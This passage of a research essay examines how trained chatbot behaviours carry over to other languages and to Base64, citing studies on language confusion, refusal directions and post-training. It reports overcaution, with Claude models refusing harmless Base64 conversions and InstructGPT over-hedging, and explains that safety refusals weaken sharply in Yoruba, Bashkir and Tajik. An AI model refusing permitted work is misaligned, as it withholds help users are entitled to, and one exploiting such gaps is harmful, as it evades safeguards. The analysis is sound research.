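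Poor understanding is still a plausible reason for that limit. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating text through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 in high-resource languages and 75.4 in African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Translation requires writing as well as reading, so a model with a low score may understand more than it can express.

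### Replying in the user's language

A chatbot that receives a question in Arabic should normally answer in Arabic. Researchers call the failure to do so "language confusion", and it ranges from a whole reply in the wrong language to a single stray word. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a test of it in 15 languages with two pass rates:

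```
line-level pass rate = replies with every line in the right language
                       / all replies

word-level pass rate = replies that also contain no stray foreign words
                       / replies that pass the line-level test
```

The line-level test uses language identification software to check the lines of each reply. The word-level test then checks the replies that pass for English words or characters from a foreign script. If 90 of 100 replies pass the first test and 81 of those 90 pass the second, both pass rates are 90%, and the share of entirely correct replies is their product, 81%.

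When users wrote in the language they wanted back, GPT-4o passed the line-level test for answering in the right language 98.9% of the time, Mistral Large 69.9% and the chat version of Llama 2 70B 48.3%. The task was harder when users asked in English for an answer in another language. GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 92.4%, and Command R's, a Cohere model, fell from 98.6% to 68.1%. Pass rates were lower for complicated prompts, but not clearly lower for long ones.

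Marchisio and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions. These are the average line-level pass rates in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Llama 2 could write these languages before post-training, but then learned to answer in English. Llama 3 still tended to do this, but Llama 3.1 70B answered in the right language 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages. The base models also had high rates, but they didn't necessarily answer well. A base model may just continue a Korean text in Korean, and the base version of Command R often translated a foreign-language instruction instead of carrying it out.

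Experiments on that base version suggest that the choice of training examples is the cause. Its pass rate across all the languages was 86.2%. Training on English examples alone lowered the rate to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% of its examples in other languages raised it to 98.3%. The model could also switch languages on request before any post-training, if the prompt included worked examples. When asked in English to write in another language, it passed 1.1% of the time with the bare prompt and 95.0% of the time with five examples, none of them in the language it had to write.

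Stray words have a simpler cause, the randomness in how tokens are chosen. In a small sample of Command R's Chinese replies, the model switched to English at points where it had several plausible next tokens (an average of 3.56, against 1.61 elsewhere) and an English one was sometimes picked by chance. The word-level pass rate in six languages was 97.2% with no randomness and 86.5% with the most randomness tested. A single wrong word is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to learn the behaviour.

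A model's skill at a task can also vary independently of whether it replies in the right language. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave small models worked examples in one language and questions in another. The models' performance with a language pair on tasks such as classifying topics did not consistently predict how often they answered in the wrong language.

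It is harder to tell what went wrong in very rare languages. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) tested models by asking them for texts in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Software identified 89% of a Gemini model's Hausa texts as Hausa and 63% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 100% and 53%. Gemini's rate in Fongbe was 100% on tightly constrained writing tasks but 12% on dialogues, so it could write text that the software identified as Fongbe but often didn't. These rates don't measure whether the text made sense, and a model can write nonsense in the language requested, as Llama 2 did in Icelandic.

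*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) avoids Marchisio and colleagues' test because the test's language detector is sometimes wrong and some of its questions naturally call for a mix of languages. A Japanese reply about AI, for example, will usually contain the Latin letters "AI".

### Factual accuracy and expressed uncertainty

Chirkova and Nikoulina's raters also scored the replies for factual accuracy, which fell from 1.80 out of 2 in English to 1.46 in the other three languages. Scores fell less for fluency (2.00 to 1.81) and for using the right language (2.00 to 1.87). Neither adding translated examples to the training data nor starting from a model with more multilingual pretraining helped.

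Some of the errors were about things the model knew in English, such as the rules of sports popular in the United States, which it explained well in English but often made up in other languages. It understood the question and gave what had the form of a helpful answer, so this looks like the third outcome. But truthfulness depends on recalling facts as well as on a trained tendency to be truthful, and the ratings don't separate the two. They also cover only 30 instructions per language and one model from 2023.

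The habit of expressing uncertainty comes more clearly from post-training. OpenAI told the people who rated InstructGPT's answers to reward humility, and the company suspects this made the model hedge too much. When asked in English what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

One could test whether such caution carries over by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy in each language. As an invented example, suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% in both English and Yoruba, but its accuracy is 90% in English and 60% in Yoruba. The way it expresses confidence has carried over to Yoruba, but that confidence is justified only in English.

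The probability a model assigns to its answer is distinct from the uncertainty it expresses, because the model may not report that probability to the user. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of written reasoning, records this probability for four models on 1,347 questions in each of several languages. It treats the probability as having less room to fall in lower-resource languages, which implies that the models start out less certain there. A model that expressed this uncertainty would warn users more often in Yoruba than in English, but a lower internal probability does not guarantee that it will.

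A model's statements about its own limits can also depend on the prompt. In the MEGA comparison, GPT-3.5's statements that it didn't understand Quechua depended on the language of the worked examples, so they were unreliable evidence of whether it could read the questions.

### Declining harmful requests

Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this behaviour with the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights declined 90% to 99.6% of the requests in English, 71% to 92% in Korean, and 17% to 43% in Yoruba. Refusal carried over well to most of the European languages, though Qwen 2.5 7B was less consistent than the other two models.

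The Yoruba figures may largely reflect poor understanding rather than a failure of trained behaviour. The scoring counts any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it misreads the request or makes no sense. The researchers also used machine translation to produce the requests and to turn the replies back into English for an automatic judge, and translation errors are more likely in Yoruba than in French. The Korean results are more informative because models know Korean much better. Llama 3.1 8B declined 98% of the requests in English and 71% in Korean, and it probably understood at least some of the Korean requests it didn't decline.

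Wang and colleagues then looked for a common mechanism. They found that harmful and harmless requests produce different internal states in each model, and that this difference points in nearly the same direction in every language they examined. Their experiments indicated that the models use this shared direction to refuse requests, whether it was derived from English, German, Chinese or Thai. Outside English, the internal states for the two kinds of request were less clearly separated, so the models didn't always detect that a request should be refused.

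Yoruba was the only language in that set with very few digital resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic), and tested only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. In the table below, the resource class runs from 0 (fewest digital resources) to 5 (most). The separation score is close to 0 when the internal states for harmful and harmless requests overlap and 1 when they form two fully distinct groups.

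| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests declined | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 95.1% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 75.3% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 38.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 12.1% | 0.046 |

The directions matched the English one to varying degrees. The Belarusian direction matched it closely, and each worked for the other language. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from it. The English direction still influenced replies in Bashkir and Tajik somewhat, but the directions Ivanova derived from those two languages had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Belarusian may have done better because it shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Russian, which has far more text. Tajik shares most of its vocabulary with Persian but not its script.

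These results narrow Wang and colleagues' claim but don't contradict it, because they claimed universality only for languages in which a model already declines reliably. Neither study shows how often a model understood a request and answered it anyway. In Belarusian, Qwen failed to decline about a quarter of the requests, but a separate score for how often such requests succeed was only 16%, so some of those replies probably gave no real help. A useful control would be to have the model translate harmless requests of similar difficulty from Bashkir and Tajik. If it translated them well, poor understanding would be a much weaker explanation. All four models date from 2024, and the leading systems of 2026 may decline far more consistently.

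### Harmless questions in Base64

When a prompt is encoded, it isn't obvious which reply would count as behaving as trained. The informal trials in *LLMs Understand Base64* included "What is 2 + 3?", which is V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8= in Base64. Chatbots answered it correctly, but across such questions the post reports four kinds of reply, which would look like this for the sum above.

| Reply | Did the model understand? | Did it behave as trained? |
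|---|---|---|
| "5" | Almost certainly | Yes |
| "This says: What is 2 + 3?" | Yes | It did not answer the question |
| "NQ==" (5 in Base64) | Yes | It answered, in a form few users want |
| "I can't help with that" | Unclear | No, since the question is harmless |

The Base64 reply is what a model would give if it treated Base64 as the user's language. Replying in the language of the question helps a Korean speaker, who can usually read a Korean answer, but it is unhelpful with Base64 because few people can read "NQ==" (5). If the reply had been "Ng==" (6), a reader couldn't tell whether the model had misread the question or made an encoding error.

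Decoding a question without answering it resembles what the base version of Command R did with foreign-language instructions. This may not be a fault, because someone who pastes in a Base64 string without comment may well want to know what it says. A fairer test would add a plain English sentence such as "Answer the question below." If the model still only decoded the string, it would have understood the instruction but failed to follow it.

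Trained caution can carry over to encoded text even when the text is harmless. Three Claude models are missing from the *Base64Bench* results partly because they refused to convert harmless strings, although their developers presumably hadn't trained them to avoid Base64. Refusal rates on harmful requests alone can't reveal this problem, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

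The post shows that all four replies occur, but it doesn't show how often, since it gives no counts or model versions. Zheng and colleagues' tests with text split into single characters are stronger evidence that post-training teaches chat models to write ordinary English no matter how odd a request looks.

The table below ranks the behaviours by how well they carry over from English.

| Behaviour | Strength of transfer | Where it weakens |
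|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Strong in languages with plenty of pretraining text, and usual in Base64 in informal trials | Languages the model barely understands; some formatting demands |
| Replying in the user's language | Strong if post-training includes a few languages | Some models post-trained mostly on English; English requests for another language; very rare languages |
| Declining harmful requests | Strong in most well-documented languages in small open models, partial in Korean and Belarusian | Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, where poor understanding may explain much of the loss |
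| Factual accuracy | Partial even in French, Portuguese and Russian | Facts that the model can state in English but not in the user's language |
| Expressing uncertainty | Unclear | Lower internal certainty need not lead to more warnings for the user |

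## Why trained behaviour can fail where understanding succeeds, and what follows

One explanation for this uneven transfer is that post-training covers fewer forms of text than pretraining does. The coverage argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining includes many more forms of text than post-training.
2. Post-training changes a model's replies through features (internal patterns that respond to particular kinds of content) that are active in its training examples.
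3. Some unfamiliar inputs activate the features a model needs to understand them, but not the features that trigger the trained behaviour.
4. A model can therefore understand such an input without responding as it was trained to.

According to *SG-Bench* (2024), Wei and colleagues named this "mismatched generalization" in 2023 and proposed it as a main reason safety training fails. The idea has a precedent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which describes agents trained by reward that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

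### How much post-training covers

The claim that pretraining is broader than post-training is the easiest to accept. Pretraining can include any form of text found on the web. By contrast, the post-training experiments on language transfer used only a few thousand conversations, and InstructGPT's examples were nearly all in English. But developers of leading models rarely publish their post-training data. Post-training on programming tasks probably includes some Base64 in files and logs, so the gap may be smaller for Base64 than for Bashkir.

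A gap in post-training coverage doesn't always cause a failure. Versions of PaLM 2 post-trained in a single language followed instructions to some extent in all 11 other languages tested. The argument therefore depends on how post-training works inside the model.

### Learning an ability or selecting a response

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which training changes the response it gives but not its ability. They trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

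The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model's accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, since it did so under label A, but the training had selected Alice, the character who refuses questions labelled B. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the names with languages, so that one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

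Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a weighted mixture of policies, or ways of responding:

```
P(reply | prompt) = w1·P1(reply | prompt) + w2·P2(reply | prompt) + …
```

The policies' weights *w* add up to 1. In an idealized version where training changes only these weights, the researchers prove that every policy earning less than the maximum reward eventually disappears. Among policies that earn the maximum, those with larger starting weights gain weight faster.

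The second result matters for post-training in English because the habits of following instructions in any form and following them only in English earn the same reward there. The starting weights below are invented, and the later ones follow from the researchers' equations.

| Policy | Reward in English | Starting weight | Later weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions in any form | 1 | 10% | 88% |
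| Follow instructions in English, continue other text | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| Continue all text | 0 | 85% | 4% |

If the first two starting weights were swapped, the narrow habit would reach 88% instead. Both models would then follow English instructions 96% of the time, and no test in English could distinguish them. The difference between them comes from the tendency each model had before post-training.

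This result supports the claim that training can attach a behaviour to incidental details of the training examples. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure into their model and present it as proof that such failures are possible. Real models may not contain such neatly separated policies, so the experiment can't show how often post-training works this way.

### Meaning shared across languages

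Studies of models' internal states seriously challenge the premise that an input can reach one set of features without the other. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model converts different kinds of input into a common representation in its middle layers, works on it there, and converts the result into the required form near the end.

In tests on 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, four models produced more similar internal states for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The informal comparison of one sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 didn't include unrelated sentences as a baseline. The effect also appeared in arithmetic. An expression such as "5+3" produced a state more similar to that of "two plus six", which has the same value, than to those of expressions with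 other values.

The researchers also changed the shared representation to see whether this would affect the output. They took the difference between Llama 3's internal states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. The text became more positive, or more negative when they reversed the change, and the English words usually worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. In arithmetic, they pushed models completing "4=1+" towards 2 instead of the correct 3. With a strong enough push, the models wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of such cases, which kept the equation true, so the altered representation had evidently affected the rest of the calculation as well as the next number.

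If a model represents a Spanish request the same way as its English translation, a behaviour attached to that representation should carry over to Spanish. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training on English examples of preferred and rejected text made models less likely to produce toxic text in other languages. The improvement was larger in languages whose sentences could be matched more accurately to their English translations using the model's internal states. Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, and less related languages in other scripts benefited least.

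Shared representations don't seem to depend on English dominating the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found them in models trained on various language mixtures, including some with no dominant language. Larger models may share more. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

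Language models only partly share internal representations across languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared Llama 3 8B's internal states for 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The states were grouped by language in the early layers, converged towards the middle layers and separated again near the end, but some languages converged more than others. Two inputs can also have similar internal states overall and still differ in one feature that a trained behaviour depends on.

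The coverage argument therefore needs a weaker third premise, that an unfamiliar input activates the relevant features too weakly rather than not at all. The results on declining requests fit this premise, since the models used a similar internal signal across many languages but separated the two kinds of request less clearly outside English. There is much less evidence for codes. Fang and colleagues found signs of internal decoding when a prompt replaced words consistently, but that is far from showing that a Base64 question activates the same features as a plain one.

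### Partial understanding

A simpler explanation is that the capability score overstates how much the model understood. Suppose a user asks in Bashkir for three ways to keep bread fresh, in under 50 words. A model that recognizes only "bread" and "fresh" could write something relevant but miss both the number of ways and the word limit. It might still answer a multiple-choice question about the request correctly, because the gist is enough to rule out the wrong options. Following the instruction requires understanding every detail, so a test of understanding has to be at least as demanding.

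*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) trained models in English to produce less biased and less toxic text. The amount of pretraining data in a language best explained how well the effect transferred to it. Partial understanding predicts this, but the result fits the weaker coverage argument equally well, because more data probably also brings a language's internal representations closer to those of English.

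Partial understanding can't explain every failure. A chatbot that responds to an encoded question by transcribing it perfectly has understood all the words, so its failure to answer must have another cause.

### Understanding that comes too late

A model might also understand the whole input too late, after the layers that would have triggered the trained behaviour. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but the model can't send a result from layer 18 back to layer 5. If a 32-layer model needs its first 18 layers to decode a question, only the remaining 14 can act on the meaning when it chooses the first token of its reply. Once the model writes out the decoded question, those words enter at the bottom layer as ordinary text, and every layer can use them.

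As Llama 3 read Chinese text, Wu and colleagues translated its internal states directly into predictions of the next word. In the early layers, they could read neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent better than chance, and the English word became clearly more probable only after layer 17. These results are only suggestive, because the method shows when a prediction becomes readable in the model's output vocabulary. The model may have represented the input's meaning earlier, in a form the method misses.

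Understanding can also build up over the course of a text. A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences generally had more features in common than the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so the increase probably reflects shared meaning. A one-line question gives a model less context than a paragraph does, so trained behaviour might be more likely to fail on it.

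If trained behaviour fails because the model understands a request late, the model should sometimes correct itself partway through a reply. Anthropic traced one case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a request and declined only after finishing its sentence. The model's tendency to complete sentences grammatically also contributed to the delay, so this case doesn't show how much of it came from late understanding.

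### What a predictor expects after a Base64 question

The remaining explanation is the kind of document the prompt resembles. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and an answer is just one possible continuation of a question.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. A model learns to predict what this camera will record. Given a prompt, a good predictor in effect infers what situation probably produced those words, then predicts what else that situation would produce.

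Hubinger and colleagues show the effect of a small cue with a version of GPT-3.5. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit.) The model's knowledge of the subject was the same in both cases, but the second prompt resembled a different document. Each result is a single sample, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's post-training makes the results harder to interpret.

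The question "What is 2 + 3?" is V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8= in Base64. A web page could contain this string for many reasons, and the text likely to follow it depends on the reason.

| Where the string appears | Likely continuation |
|---|---|
| A list of encoded records | Another Base64 string |
| A program | A closing quotation mark and more code |
| A Base64 tutorial | "What is 2 + 3?" |
| A puzzle forum | The decoded question, perhaps with its answer |
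| A conversation with a chatbot | "5" |

The equals sign at the end makes it unlikely that the string continues, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the rows. A pretrained model that can decode the string perfectly might still write more code, which would be a good prediction if most such strings come from programs.

Post-trained models receive a much stronger cue, because the software puts markers around the user's message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one Base64 string in 1,000 comes from a chatbot conversation, and that the markers are 100,000 times as common in these conversations as elsewhere. The markers then raise the odds of a chatbot conversation from 1:999 to about 100:1. This could explain why chatbots usually answer Base64 questions even if their post-training contained few of them. But the markers don't determine whether the reply decodes the text or answers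 it, since users paste encoded text into chatbots for both purposes.

Several earlier results fit this explanation, including GPT-3's extra story ideas and base models' misspelled replies to text split into single characters. Those models understood at least part of the input, and post-training changed the kind of text they produced.

Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model trained on human feedback is best described as a predictor. The explanation also doesn't require a model to contain an explicit idea of a document, because learned associations between forms of text and their usual continuations would have the same effect. If these associations are responsible, the explanation overlaps with the coverage argument, because narrow post-training leaves more of them in place.

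### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what should happen as models grow and when a model writes out the plain text before answering.

| Explanation | As models grow | When the model decodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | Uncertain, since models read more forms but also share more features between them | The behaviour should usually return |
| Partial understanding | Failures should decline as reading improves | It should return only if the decoded text is accurate |
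| Late understanding | Failures should decline if decoding takes up a smaller share of the layers | It should usually return, even if the model's first reply was wrong |
| A different kind of document | Failures may persist until post-training changes the expected reply | The model may decode the text and stop |

A further test would add a neutral English sentence to the prompt, such as "A chatbot user sent this message", which identifies the kind of document without translating the question or saying what to do with it. The sentence should help a lot if the model's response depends on the kind of document, but very little if the model can't read the question. Researchers could run the test on harmless questions and use a separate translation task to measure how well the model reads each encoding, script or language.

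The evidence suggests that different forms fail for different reasons. Partial understanding most plausibly explains much of the loss in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The document explanation best fits a chatbot that decodes a Base64 question but doesn't answer it. Korean is harder to classify, because models read it fairly well but may still miss details. Late understanding could explain failures with encodings, but none of the studies above tests it directly.

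### Whether post-training is shallow

People sometimes call post-training shallow because of these failures. The word can mean that training changes little, is easily undone or applies narrowly. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, training mainly changed which existing response appeared, so it was shallow in the sense that it added little new ability, but this doesn't mean it was easy to undo.

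Earlier studies generally found that further training easily weakens safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a different result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Their gains in safety persisted after they were trained to be more helpful. The effects of post-training also sometimes generalise, since instruction following carries over to languages that its examples never included. It is therefore too broad to call post-training shallow, though a behaviour that is durable in English can still be unreliable in Bashkir.

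### What a test in English can certify

The case against relying on English tests is much stronger. Post-training made Llama 2 70B usually reply in English to users of several other languages, which a test in English would have missed. The weights calculated above show that, in principle, two models can behave identically in English and differently everywhere else.

Test results in English are still evidence about other languages, probably most of all about those the model represents internally much as it does English, such as Spanish. Developers could measure this similarity with harmless translated sentences and focus their behavioural tests on the languages where it is weakest.

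### Whether behavioural training must keep pace with capability

As a model learns to read more forms of text, its trained behaviour could fail on more inputs. On this view, developers must extend behavioural training whenever capability grows. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers some support. The researchers trained "students" to imitate safe or unsafe "teachers" in two settings, a simulated drone and a language model that handled customer records. On the training tasks, the drone students imitated both kinds of teacher equally well, with an error of 0.1. The language model's error was 1.38 with the safe teacher and 1.00 with the unsafe one, a difference within the variation between runs. On new tasks, however, students of safe teachers did considerably worse than students of unsafe teachers.

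Barzdukas and colleagues constructed a more extreme case using questions marked with different years. After training on questions marked 2025, the model did better on those but still did poorly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions fixed its performance on those but didn't help with 2027. If real models behaved this way, developers could fix each failure but the model would still fail on the next kind of question.

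A larger model may need fewer examples in each new language because its representations are shared across languages. PaLM 2, for instance, improved noticeably with only a few dozen examples in other languages. Testing probably has to expand with the range of forms a model can read, but there is no good evidence that training data must grow in proportion.

### Wider training data

The most direct remedy is to include more forms in post-training. In the idealized mixture of policies, even a small share of examples in other forms makes the narrow habit's average reward lower than the broad one's. The narrow habit then eventually disappears, though real training may stop long before that.

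Training examples in Base64 cost almost nothing to produce, but good examples in Bashkir require translators or native speakers. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* still recommends training in the language where the behaviour is needed, particularly if that language has little pretraining data. English-only training also had side effects in other languages, including a tendency to write in the wrong language.

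Wider post-training can't replace missing pretraining. Llama 2 wrote mostly nonsense in Icelandic, and more examples of good behaviour would not have taught it enough of the language to be useful.

### Aligned representations

Developers could instead train a model to produce similar internal states for the same message in different forms. A behaviour learned in English would then be more likely to carry over to those forms without separate examples. The correlation between matching sentences and reduced toxicity makes this promising, but it doesn't prove that making the internal states more similar would improve transfer.

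In Ivanova's experiments, strengthening the internal signal for declining, taken from English, nearly eliminated failures to decline in Belarusian but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that the method has limits. A stronger signal also can't help a model tell apart requests it doesn't understand.

Complete alignment would be undesirable, because a model must keep track of the user's language to reply in it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that changing a small set of language features in the final layers can change the output language. A model could therefore represent meaning the same way across languages in its middle layers and still represent the language separately.

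### Restoring plain text first

For Base64 and other public encodings, the simplest fix is to have an ordinary program decode the text before the model answers. The model can then use everything it learned from plain text. Under all four explanations, this should help most if the software places the decoded text in the user's message. If the model writes the decoded text in its own reply, it may look like a finished answer.

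Models can also restore the text themselves, as Qwen3-30B did with noisy arithmetic problems. Machine translation into English helped GPT-4 with Burmese stories. Both results are about capability, but a behaviour that depends on understanding should benefit too.

Restoration works less well when there is no exact plain version. A translation can lose a joke, a level of politeness or the point of a proverb, and translation is least reliable in the languages where it is most needed. The software may not have the key to a cipher. Automatic decoding can defeat the user's purpose even with Base64, for example when a programmer asks why an encoded string has the wrong number of equals signs. The software should therefore keep the original next to the decoded version.
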